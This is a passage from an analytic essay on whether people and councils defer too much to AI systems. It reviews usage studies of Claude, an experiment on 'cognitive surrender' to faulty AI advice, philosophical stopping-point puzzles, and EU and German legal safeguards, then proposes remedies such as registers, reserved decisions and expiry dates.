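Much of the detailed evidence comes from conversations with Claude, because AI companies rarely let outsiders study their records. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 249,834 chats from two weeks in April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, such as how much harm a mistake would do, and a Claude model answered each question for every chat. The researchers did not read the chats themselves.

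About a third of the chats contained no task. Of the rest, 56% concerned something consequential, meaning that a mistake could affect other people, be hard to undo or cost an organisation a lot. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes, with about 24% of those chats in the top category. Anthropic (2026) wrote in an August summary of the results that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, but that figure excludes the chats with no task. The share of all chats is about 37%.

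People seem to have kept control of most of this work. In 72% of chats, the person led and Claude assisted. In about 18%, Claude worked largely alone, most often on jobs such as making slides or converting documents. People also took more care when the stakes were higher. They used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of chats about trivial tasks and 13% of chats about high-stakes tasks, and the high-stakes chats were nearly twice as long.

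This counts against the idea that people simply hand over whatever matters most, but someone can appear to supervise a chat closely and still defer to the AI. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether to accept £8,000 to settle a dispute with her builder. She asks for two explanations, accepts the offer because Claude recommends it, and rewrites Claude's draft letter in her own words. She has led the conversation and reworked the output, but she has deferred to Claude on whether to accept the offer.

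The ratings are also less reliable than the size of the sample suggests. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public conversations. The model's answers at first matched their own labels 56% of the time, and they reworded the questions until every answer matched. Even without such tuning, a model that was right 80% of the time would get all ten right about one time in nine. Anthropic reports that some outside researchers' questions worked well on the public conversations but produced misleading categories on real Claude chats. The chats cover only two weeks, so they cannot show whether people hand over more to AI than they used to.

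### Letting AI run a life

In *Who's in Charge?*, a team that included David Duvenaud looked for change over time. They first had Claude models rate 1.5 million chats from one week in December 2025. One rating covered the risk that people will act against their values because they let AI make decisions that express those values. Its top level describes a user who outsources many decisions and actions across different areas of life, which is close to what accumulation would mean for an individual. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 chats reached that level, or 150 to 1,500 chats in the sample.

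In some extreme cases, one group of users consulted Claude before virtually every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. Another group had it write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. In about 270 chats, people showed signs of having acted against their own values because of what Claude said, and many regretted it immediately.

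However, the rating would miss most of the deferrals in the puzzle because it puts help with technical or low-stakes tasks at the bottom of the scale. A man could let Claude settle his tax return, boiler settings and route to work, and get no score. The team wanted to find people whom AI might lead away from their own values, but the council's difficulty arises even when every deferral serves the reasons the council already has.

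To measure the trend, the team used more than 500,000 chats from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with at least a moderate risk of distorting people's beliefs, values or actions rose, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the most personal subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

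A change in who leaves ratings might explain the increase. Suppose 1,000 rated chats include 50 worrying ones and 400 complaints about simple mistakes. If Claude improves and the complaints fall to 100, the worrying chats rise from 5% of the total to about 7%, although their number stays at 50. The team mentions this possibility but does not settle on a cause.

Users gave the worrying chats a thumbs up more often than average. The team suggests this may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. If so, companies that train their models to please users have little commercial reason to discourage deferral.

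### Supervision and experience

Coding provides better evidence about checking, because Anthropic can link one user's sessions over time. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can turn off these requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these requests about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions.

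That looks like the second sign of accumulation, but experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by Claude) compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Interruptions are an imperfect measure of checking, though. About 32% of them supplied missing technical information or corrected Claude, and 17% came from people who found Claude slow or excessive. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they would inform or correct Claude in about three turns in 100. Another 14% came from people who now had enough help to carry on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, though they were taking back only part of a coding job.

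Some of the rise in unapproved work may also come from cautious users quitting. Suppose that 20 of 100 newcomers let Claude work without approval and 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit before their 750th session, 20 of the remaining 50 users let it work without approval. The rate has doubled from 20% to 40% without anybody changing their habits.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that rated the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. This is reassuring about each action, but it doesn't show that many could be reversed together, since the council with 200 staff in reserve could also reverse any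 one of its deferrals.

These figures date from late 2025 and early 2026 and mostly cover software, where people can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic warns that the pattern may not hold in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

### Following wrong advice

Experiments can test whether people notice bad advice when they are able to detect it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", their term for uncritically accepting an AI system's answers instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants solved puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong but a little thought reveals the right one. Some could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to give wrong answers to some puzzles.

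Participants got only about 31% of the puzzles right when the assistant's advice was faulty, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They got roughly 70% right when the advice was good, judging by the size of the effect Shaw and Nave report in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

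The researchers then tried to make people more or less careful. In a second experiment, with 485 participants, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In a third, people earned money for correct answers and learned how they had done. Both changes affected overall accuracy, but faulty advice still lowered it. People who trusted AI more followed bad advice more often, while people who enjoyed thinking hard, or were better at solving unfamiliar problems, resisted it more.

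Bad advice does little damage if it is rare. On these figures, an assistant that was wrong about one puzzle in 20 would reduce people's overall accuracy from about 70% to 68%, so the experiments do not show that people are foolish to follow a good system. But they suggest that people would be poor at finding the eight planning applications in 46 on which the council is right and the system is wrong, even when they could spot the mistakes.

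The rise in confidence may be more serious for a council that relies on being able to take decisions back. Councillors who feel surer after each piece of bad advice have no obvious reason to reconsider. But these experiments tested people on puzzles and do not show whether someone surrenders more after a year of using AI than on the first day. The coding data suggest that practice makes people more willing to step in, at least in some work.

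### A company that builds AI with AI

Anthropic provides the most detailed case of one organisation handing over work to AI. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate that the share led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Anthropic had its own models rate the work to produce these figures, and people still supervised the part that Claude led.

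An earlier staff survey helps show what "led" might mean. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Staff said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work. Yet Claude led less than 1% of research and development six months later. Staff may have overestimated how much they could delegate, but it seems more likely that leading is a stricter standard than full delegation. An engineer can hand over the whole job of writing a test while still deciding what to build and why the test matters.

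A later study of coding supports this distinction. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, involving about 235,000 people, and found that people made most of the planning decisions while Claude made most of the execution decisions. The rise to 26% would matter most for self-government if it meant that people had begun to defer to AI on planning too.

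The percentage alone doesn't show whether people gave anything up. Suppose Anthropic's researchers led 100 projects in February and Claude led none. If people still led the same 100 in August and Claude led 35 new ones, Claude's share would be 26% even though nobody had handed over a project. If the total had stayed at 100, the same share would mean people had handed over 26. A company growing as quickly as Anthropic could easily be giving Claude some new projects and some that people used to lead.

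There is some evidence that supervision has loosened. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff therefore had good reason to step in less, as the service conception would predict, and the fall is consistent with a series of justified deferrals. The 2025 survey also raised the question of whether engineers who delegate more will keep the technical skill to check the results.

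Anthropic's use of AI is unlikely to be typical, because its staff build the system, know its weaknesses and work in the field where it performs best. But it is an example of how quickly the share can change once a system becomes good enough. A town council whose share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months might have held only one budget debate in that time.

### AI in government

Public bodies have given AI some prominent roles, but an official title does not show that anyone defers to it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said that it would take over decisions on public contracts step by step. The appointment did not itself award a contract. Whether officials are deferring depends on how they use the system's recommendations. They are deferring if they approve whichever bid it ranks first, and they could defer to a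 spreadsheet in the same way. Diella is only an adviser if officials write the criteria, read its ranking of the bids and choose the winner themselves.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. By his account, he treated their answers as advice and made up his own mind. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. That gives AI some influence over what politicians say, but they still decide how to vote.

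None of these cases shows that an AI system decided a matter of government. Porto Alegre's council came closer when it unknowingly passed a law that ChatGPT had written. That case also suggests why deferrals are hard to count, since an official who adopts an AI's answer has good reason not to tell anyone. Public announcements may therefore exaggerate deferral in some places and miss most of it in others.

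### How far AI has spread at work

In early 2026 AI agents were still concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's study of agents. Fields such as finance, sales and customer service each made up a few per cent at most. The count probably exaggerates software's share, because coding takes many small actions. Most stretches of work were also short, with a median turn in Claude Code of about 45 seconds. Anthropic concluded that people allow its models less independence than the models could handle. A firm that uses agents only to write software may defer to them heavily there, but it still makes its other decisions without them.

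Other figures seem to show much deeper use, though they measure delegated work, which may not include decisions. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) said that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation". A high rate is to be expected, because companies often connect Claude directly to their own software, with no person in the conversation. A firm that has Claude sort 10,000 invoices a day by rules its managers wrote has delegated a lot of work but perhaps no decisions. By contrast, Anthropic found in January 2026 that just over half of conversations on Claude's chat site involved people learning, getting feedback or working through a task with Claude.

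The best evidence that AI is reaching more kinds of work comes from Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which reported that 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. This is a real increase in breadth, but it describes occupations, not the individual people in them. If an accountant's job has 20 tasks and five accountants each use AI for a different one, AI is used for a quarter of the occupation's tasks, even though each accountant uses it for only one.

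AI use may still deepen. In its June report on AI and the economy, Anthropic (2026) found that the people who used Claude in the most automated way also expected AI to take on more of their tasks. They may be right, since they know their own work well, but they may also just be enthusiastic about AI.

### One person across many fields

Nearly all these figures count chats, sessions, actions or occupations. To see whether deferrals are accumulating, we would need to count the kinds of decision that a single person or public body has handed over to AI. Suppose that 100 councils each let AI settle one kind of decision, different for each council. Their combined records would show AI settling 100 kinds of decision, yet each council would still settle the other 99 itself. The combined records would look the same if one council handed over all 100 kinds and the others handed over none.

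Privacy protections make the two situations hard to tell apart. The tool that Anthropic and its outside partners use reports only on groups of similar chats, and *Who's in Charge?* could not follow anyone from one chat to the next. A man might let Claude settle his diet on Monday, his job application on Tuesday and a quarrel with his sister on Wednesday, and each chat would show only one of those decisions. The rate of severe cases could therefore greatly understate how many people rely on Claude this way. It could also overstate the number, because 1,500 severe chats might come from 1,500 people or from 30 people with 50 chats each.

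Linking the chats would solve only part of the problem, because an AI company cannot see what its customers ask a rival. *Who's in Charge?* cites more than 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, so many people rely on the same company. But some of them may use it only for recipes and take their legal questions elsewhere, while others ask it about everything. If the system failed, the second group would be affected much more.

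Chat records also don't show what people did afterwards. The woman who asked about her builder might have changed her mind overnight, called a solicitor, or accepted the £8,000 and never thought about it again. Researchers would need to follow the same people and councils for several years, across all the systems they use, to find out who decided each matter and whether anyone later reopened it.

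## Whether a limit on the total can be set and applied

Even a complete count of a council's deferrals would not show how many are too many. If the council decides to stop at 40 of its 100 kinds of decision, anyone can ask why it does not stop at 41, since a town that has deferred on 41 looks no less self-governing than one that has deferred on 40. Legislators often draw lines like this. People do not suddenly become fit to vote at 18, but an election needs a list of voters, and 18 works about as well as any age near it. So arbitrariness is a poor reason to reject a limit. It is harder to justify keeping to the limit when crossing it would bring a clear benefit and do no visible harm.

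### Stopping when no single step is a mistake

The self-torturer, who earns money each time he turns up his pain by an amount too small to feel, has the same problem. Quinn answered that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and then keep to it. If he plans to stop at setting 300, he will want the money for 301 when he gets there. But he knew that when he made the plan, so he has learned nothing that counts against it. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan still binds someone who correctly foresaw the temptation, even if he has to turn down something he would prefer.

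Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that breaking such a plan is always irrational. Suppose someone plans to stop at 25, changes her mind, and stops at 26. She is richer, feels no different, and still finds the result acceptable, so it is hard to say what she did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that someone who abandons her plan at 25 can expect to continue to the highest setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has every reason to stop before then, with or without a plan. People who browse the web when they have a memo to write usually stop in time to finish it, without deciding in advance exactly when to stop.

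That reply is convincing for one person but less so for a council, whose members change at every election. Suppose the council reopens the question before each deferral past 40, and each vote has a 1 in 50 chance of ending deferrals for good. There is then about a 45% chance that it will make 40 more deferrals and reach 80, the point at which the town in an earlier example stopped governing itself. A fixed limit is therefore more useful to a council than to the self-torturer, because a council cannot count on the good sense of every later majority.

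Tenenbaum and Raffman base their own solution on what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish the book, but a writer who reads the newspaper whenever she would rather do so will never finish. They contrast this with buying milk on a route home that has seven shops. Someone who has passed six has to stop at the seventh, but writing a book has no equivalent of the seventh shop. They conclude that the writer must do enough work over the whole period, but that at any given moment she is permitted, but not required, to work when she would rather do something else. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

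On this view, the council may make the 41st deferral, or refuse it even though it would bring a gain and no visible loss. But the council has gone wrong if it makes all 100.

The view also helps when the harm is a matter of chance. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine that every cigarette carries the same small risk of causing cancer. Under standard theories of rational choice, a smoker with stable preferences then seems to have only two options, always smoking or never smoking, because every choice is the same. Suppose each deferral has a separate 0.4% chance of destroying the town's self-government, a loss of 200. The expected loss from each deferral is 0.8 and the gain is 1, so all 100 deferrals pass even the running test, but together they carry about a one in three chance of destroying self-government. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, the council could decide that this risk was too high and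 stop somewhere, without having to show that the next deferral was worse than the last.

However, permission to refuse is little comfort to people harmed by the refusal. If a man died because the council refused to make its 41st deferral, which concerned ambulances, his family could point out that the council had been equally free to make that one and refuse a later one.

Others doubt that the projects are vague. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, since a little more pain is a little worse, and that it would be strange for a writer to aim at some vague level of "good enough". If self-government is graded too, deferrals may do more harm as they accumulate, in which case the running test would give a stopping point. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that vague projects give no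 reason to revise the theory of rational choice if they are only examples of the paradox of the heap. White (2017) considers both the plan-based answer and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete. The council can defend stopping somewhere in the middle on any of these accounts, so it need not wait for philosophers to agree, but it still has the practical problem of making itself stop.

### European safeguards for single decisions

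Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The rule can apply even when a human signs off on the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

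Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include some used in hiring, education, policing and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority.

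Article 22 has applied since 2018. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

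Most of the council's decisions, such as setting a bus timetable, fall outside both articles because they are not about an individual and are unlikely to count as high-risk. If the town voluntarily applied both articles to all 100 kinds of decision, every system would have a trained overseer with the power to overrule it, and every resident could ask an official to review her case. But the overseers would rarely have good grounds to overrule systems that were usually right, and neither article requires them to do so a minimum number of times. No one would be responsible for counting how many decisions people now oversaw instead of making. The town could comply fully with both articles while its council decided nothing, and it might still be unable to take back all its decisions at once.

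### Germany's limit on transferring powers

Courts have sometimes considered the total effect of successive transfers of power. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) did so when it ruled on the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union more powers. Germany had been transferring powers by treaty since the 1951 agreement on coal and steel. The complainants, who included members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, argued that the new treaty left it too little to decide. They could bring this complaint as voters because, in the judges' view, the right to vote is worth little if the elected parliament has lost its real power.

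The judges held that either the Bundestag must keep responsibilities "of substantial political importance" or the government answerable to it must have a decisive influence on European decisions. Germany had to keep substantial room to act in the central areas of life, but not any fixed number or type of powers, and the judges saw no need to work out how many national laws the EU had influenced. They called five areas particularly sensitive: criminal law, the use of force by police and soldiers, taxing and spending, social policy, and cultural matters such as schools, family law and religion.

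The EU could still play some part in most of these. The firmest limit concerned the army, because no treaty could replace the Bundestag's vote on sending soldiers abroad.

The ruling required the EU's own institutions to be more democratic the more powers the EU had and the more independently it used them. It also required Parliament to approve later extensions of EU power, including those the treaty allowed by simplified procedures.

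The judges let the treaty stand but struck down an accompanying law because it gave the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, too small a part in future European decisions. Germany could not complete its ratification until parliament passed a law that corrected this, which it did that September. So the ruling made parliament take a role it had been willing to do without, but did not block the transfer of powers.

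Schorkopf writes in *European Union as an Association of Sovereign States* that Germany's constitutional court had not been as willing to supervise the country's membership of the EU as it had led people to expect in a 1993 case. In 2020 the judges did refuse to follow a European ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, but they objected that EU bodies had exceeded their powers. The limit on how much power Germany may give away seems never to have stopped a transfer.

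A limit like this would be harder to apply to AI. A treaty is a public act that people can challenge before it takes effect. A council can start deferring to AI simply by no longer reading the timetables it approves, which gives a court nothing to strike down. The German limit also protects the power to decide, whether or not anyone uses it. If the Bundestag kept control of the budget but passed an AI system's draft unread every year, it would still have all the powers the judges said it must keep. Finally, Germans help elect the EU's parliament and their government has a vote in its council, but an AI system has no such institutions that could be made more democratic as its role grows.

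The judges' way of choosing the sensitive areas is easier to borrow. They gave special weight to decisions that depend on a country's language, history and public debate, rather than to those Germans make best. These are also the decisions where it is least clear that an AI system could judge better.

### A running account of surveillance

Eight months later the court ruled on a German surveillance law that had made telecommunications companies store virtually all traffic data for six months without specific grounds (Federal Constitutional Court, *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional*, press release, 2010). Traffic data show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

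Data retention is not unconstitutional in itself, according to the headnotes of the German Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form* (2010). The court struck down the German rules because they provided too little protection in matters such as data security and access, and the data already collected had to be deleted. Kaiser (2010), in *German data retention provisions unconstitutional in their present form*, notes that the judgment did not affect the EU directive on which the rules were based.

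The judges also set a limit on total surveillance. The state may not record everything that citizens do in exercising their freedom, and legislators who consider a new data collection must take account of all the existing ones and show more restraint as the total rises. The judges did not say how much surveillance is too much. The limit also did not decide the case, because the data-retention law failed on its own defects.

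In a dissent from the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, Justice Eichberger wrote that there was no empirical evidence that storing the data would make people communicate less freely, and he objected that deleting the data would impair law enforcement. Anyone who limits deferral to AI can expect similar objections, because it is easier to identify the people who lose by a limit than to demonstrate the harm it is meant to prevent.

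Legal scholars developed the judges' idea into the *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, a running account of all state surveillance, as Poscher describes in *Konzept für ein periodisches Überwachungsbarometer*. Roßnagel and colleagues (2022) proposed introducing one in *Einführung einer Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*. Pohle (2019), in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt ÜGR*, thought the term overstated what such an account could achieve and objected to each part of it: the result would not measure surveillance, would not be total and would not be a calculation.

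Germany has since tried this in a pilot study, which the previous government commissioned and the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law published in 2025. The Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany’s security laws?* reports that the researchers assessed more than 3,200 statutory powers and judged most of them moderately severe. But most authorities could not provide reliable figures on how often they used these powers. The Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency* describes plans to add such figures gradually to a public website, once the authorities keep better records. The account informs debate about new laws, but it sets no maximum above which a new law would be unlawful.

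An account of deferrals would be even harder to compile. Researchers could at least find the surveillance powers in the statute book, even if they could not find out how often officials used them, but nobody has to pass a law before deferring to AI. The harm is also different, because the state carries out surveillance on citizens, whereas the council gives up its own decisions and residents benefit from each deferral. A resident who wanted to complain about the total would first have to show that it had harmed her.

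### Reserving decisions for people

The simplest way to adapt the Lisbon ruling would be to list the kinds of decision that people must make themselves. The council should probably not control this list alone, because a majority that wants another deferral could vote to shorten it. Residents could adopt the list by referendum and require another referendum to change it, or a national parliament could set the list for every town.

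In the running example, each deferral brings a gain of 1, so reserving 60 kinds of decision gives up a gain of 60. The town can reduce this loss by choosing carefully which kinds to reserve. It could let the AI system decide where ambulances wait, which saves three lives a year on the earlier figures, while the council decides how much to spend on ambulances compared with schools and youth clubs. The council could still get the spending wrong, and people might die as a result. But that choice depends more on what the residents value, so the system's advantage is likely to be smaller.

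A list of reserved decisions is most useful where self-government has no exact boundary, because it sets a fixed stopping point. It also works when each deferral does more harm than the last, if the list is long enough. A list set by a national parliament can also address harms that towns impose on one another, such as the loss of transport planners. But reserving a decision does not ensure that anyone thinks about it. Requiring councillors to publish their own proposal before seeing the system's would help, though they could still ask another system to write it.

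### A public register of deferrals

A council cannot apply the running test without knowing which decisions it has already handed over to AI. It could publish a register of every kind of decision on which it defers to AI, and an independent auditor could decide which practices count as deferral. The council would still choose when to stop. A register would take up staff time but would not make any decision worse, so it has the smallest drawback of these proposals.

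The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, but a list of systems does not show whether officials follow them. It would be better to have officials record their own answer before seeing a system's advice than to judge them by how often they overrule it, because officials who weigh good advice properly may follow it almost every time. In the planning example, a council that judged all 200 applications for itself would initially disagree with the system on about 46. If a department's records showed no disagreements, the auditor could reasonably suspect that nobody had formed a view.

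A register helps most with harms that grow with each deferral. If many towns published comparable registers, a national government could also see harms that no single council would notice. A register gives no warning of harms that have not yet appeared, so a council with a perfect record of its 62 deferrals would still not know whether a 63rd would be too many.

### Expiry dates

Deferrals could also lapse after a few years unless the council votes to renew them, which would help with losses that show up late. In the earlier example, the council noticed each loss 30 deferrals late, stopped after 55 and ended up 5.5 behind. If all 55 then expired and the council renewed only 25, the town would end up 12.5 ahead, provided that it regained its self-government along with the decisions. But letting a deferral lapse through neglect could do serious damage, so the council would need time to prepare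 people to take over.

The deferrals' expiry dates matter as much as the length of their terms. The council has to look at the total if all the deferrals expire together, but if it renews each one on a different day, it will probably consider them separately and repeat its original mistake.

German experience suggests that a compulsory review is not enough. A 2002 counter-terrorism law required an evaluation of the surveillance powers it created. Some doubtful members of parliament hoped the powers would then lapse, but they remained in force. *Die Evaluation als Bürgerrechtsfrage*, by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, criticizes the law for not specifying who should carry out the evaluation or by what criteria. As a result, the people who used the powers wrote the report. For the same reason, neither the vendor of an AI system nor the officials who depend on it should decide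 whether the town still needs it.

### Returning decisions to people from time to time

The council could take back each kind of decision for one month a year instead of waiting for a deferral to expire. This would keep its staff in practice and might reveal that a system had deteriorated. But on the earlier figures, the council gets 80% of planning applications right and the system 95%, so a month of human decisions would produce about two or three extra mistakes a year. A month of human decisions about ambulances each year would lead to one extra death every four years, on average.

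The council would have to decide where having people make the decisions was worth the resulting deaths. It could avoid the deaths by having people practise on realistic cases, as pilots do in simulators, while the system continued to make the actual decisions. That would preserve skills but not self-government, since the practice decisions would have no effect.

Taking back one kind of decision at a time would also leave the town unsure whether it could take back all of them at once. The proposal would mainly help by preventing the slow loss of skill that makes harms appear late. It does not identify the point at which the town has deferred too much.

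### Designing AI to keep people competent

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, propose changes to how people work with AI. They focus on autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine or finance, and think it requires skill and values that are really one's own. They cite evidence that using AI can weaken both. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when an AI model wrote the first draft of their report. In another, people picked up a writing assistant's opinion of social media, mostly without noticing that it was biased.

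Buijsman and colleagues propose warning people when a system is likely to fail, for example because a case is unlike those in its training data. This could help the council find the eight planning applications on which it is right and the system is wrong, but they acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. They also recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, as many professions already require, though they know of no evidence on whether this would help people notice a system's failures. They further suggest "positive friction", deliberate interruptions that make users reflect on what they value, which also needs more testing.

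There is better evidence for having people and AI work separately. In a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. Patients had further tests if either found signs of cancer. This saved work and found more cancers, and the radiologist stayed in practice because she examined the scans herself instead of just checking the AI's answers. A town could inspect its bridges in the same way. If an engineer detects 80% of dangerous faults, the system detects 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will detect 99%, but they will also raise more false alarms. The method suits questions where it is safe to act on either warning, but not decisions such as setting a bus timetable, where the town has to choose one answer.

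The makers of AI systems would decide on most of these features, but a council could require them when it buys a system. The features would take time and staff, though some would lead to better decisions. They mainly address problems that show up late, because people who keep their skills are more likely to notice when a system gets worse. But Buijsman and colleagues assess autonomy one field at a time, and they accept that losing it in one task can be worthwhile if it helps people achieve their larger goals. A council that followed their advice in every field could still hand over all 100, so it would need a separate limit on how many it hands over.
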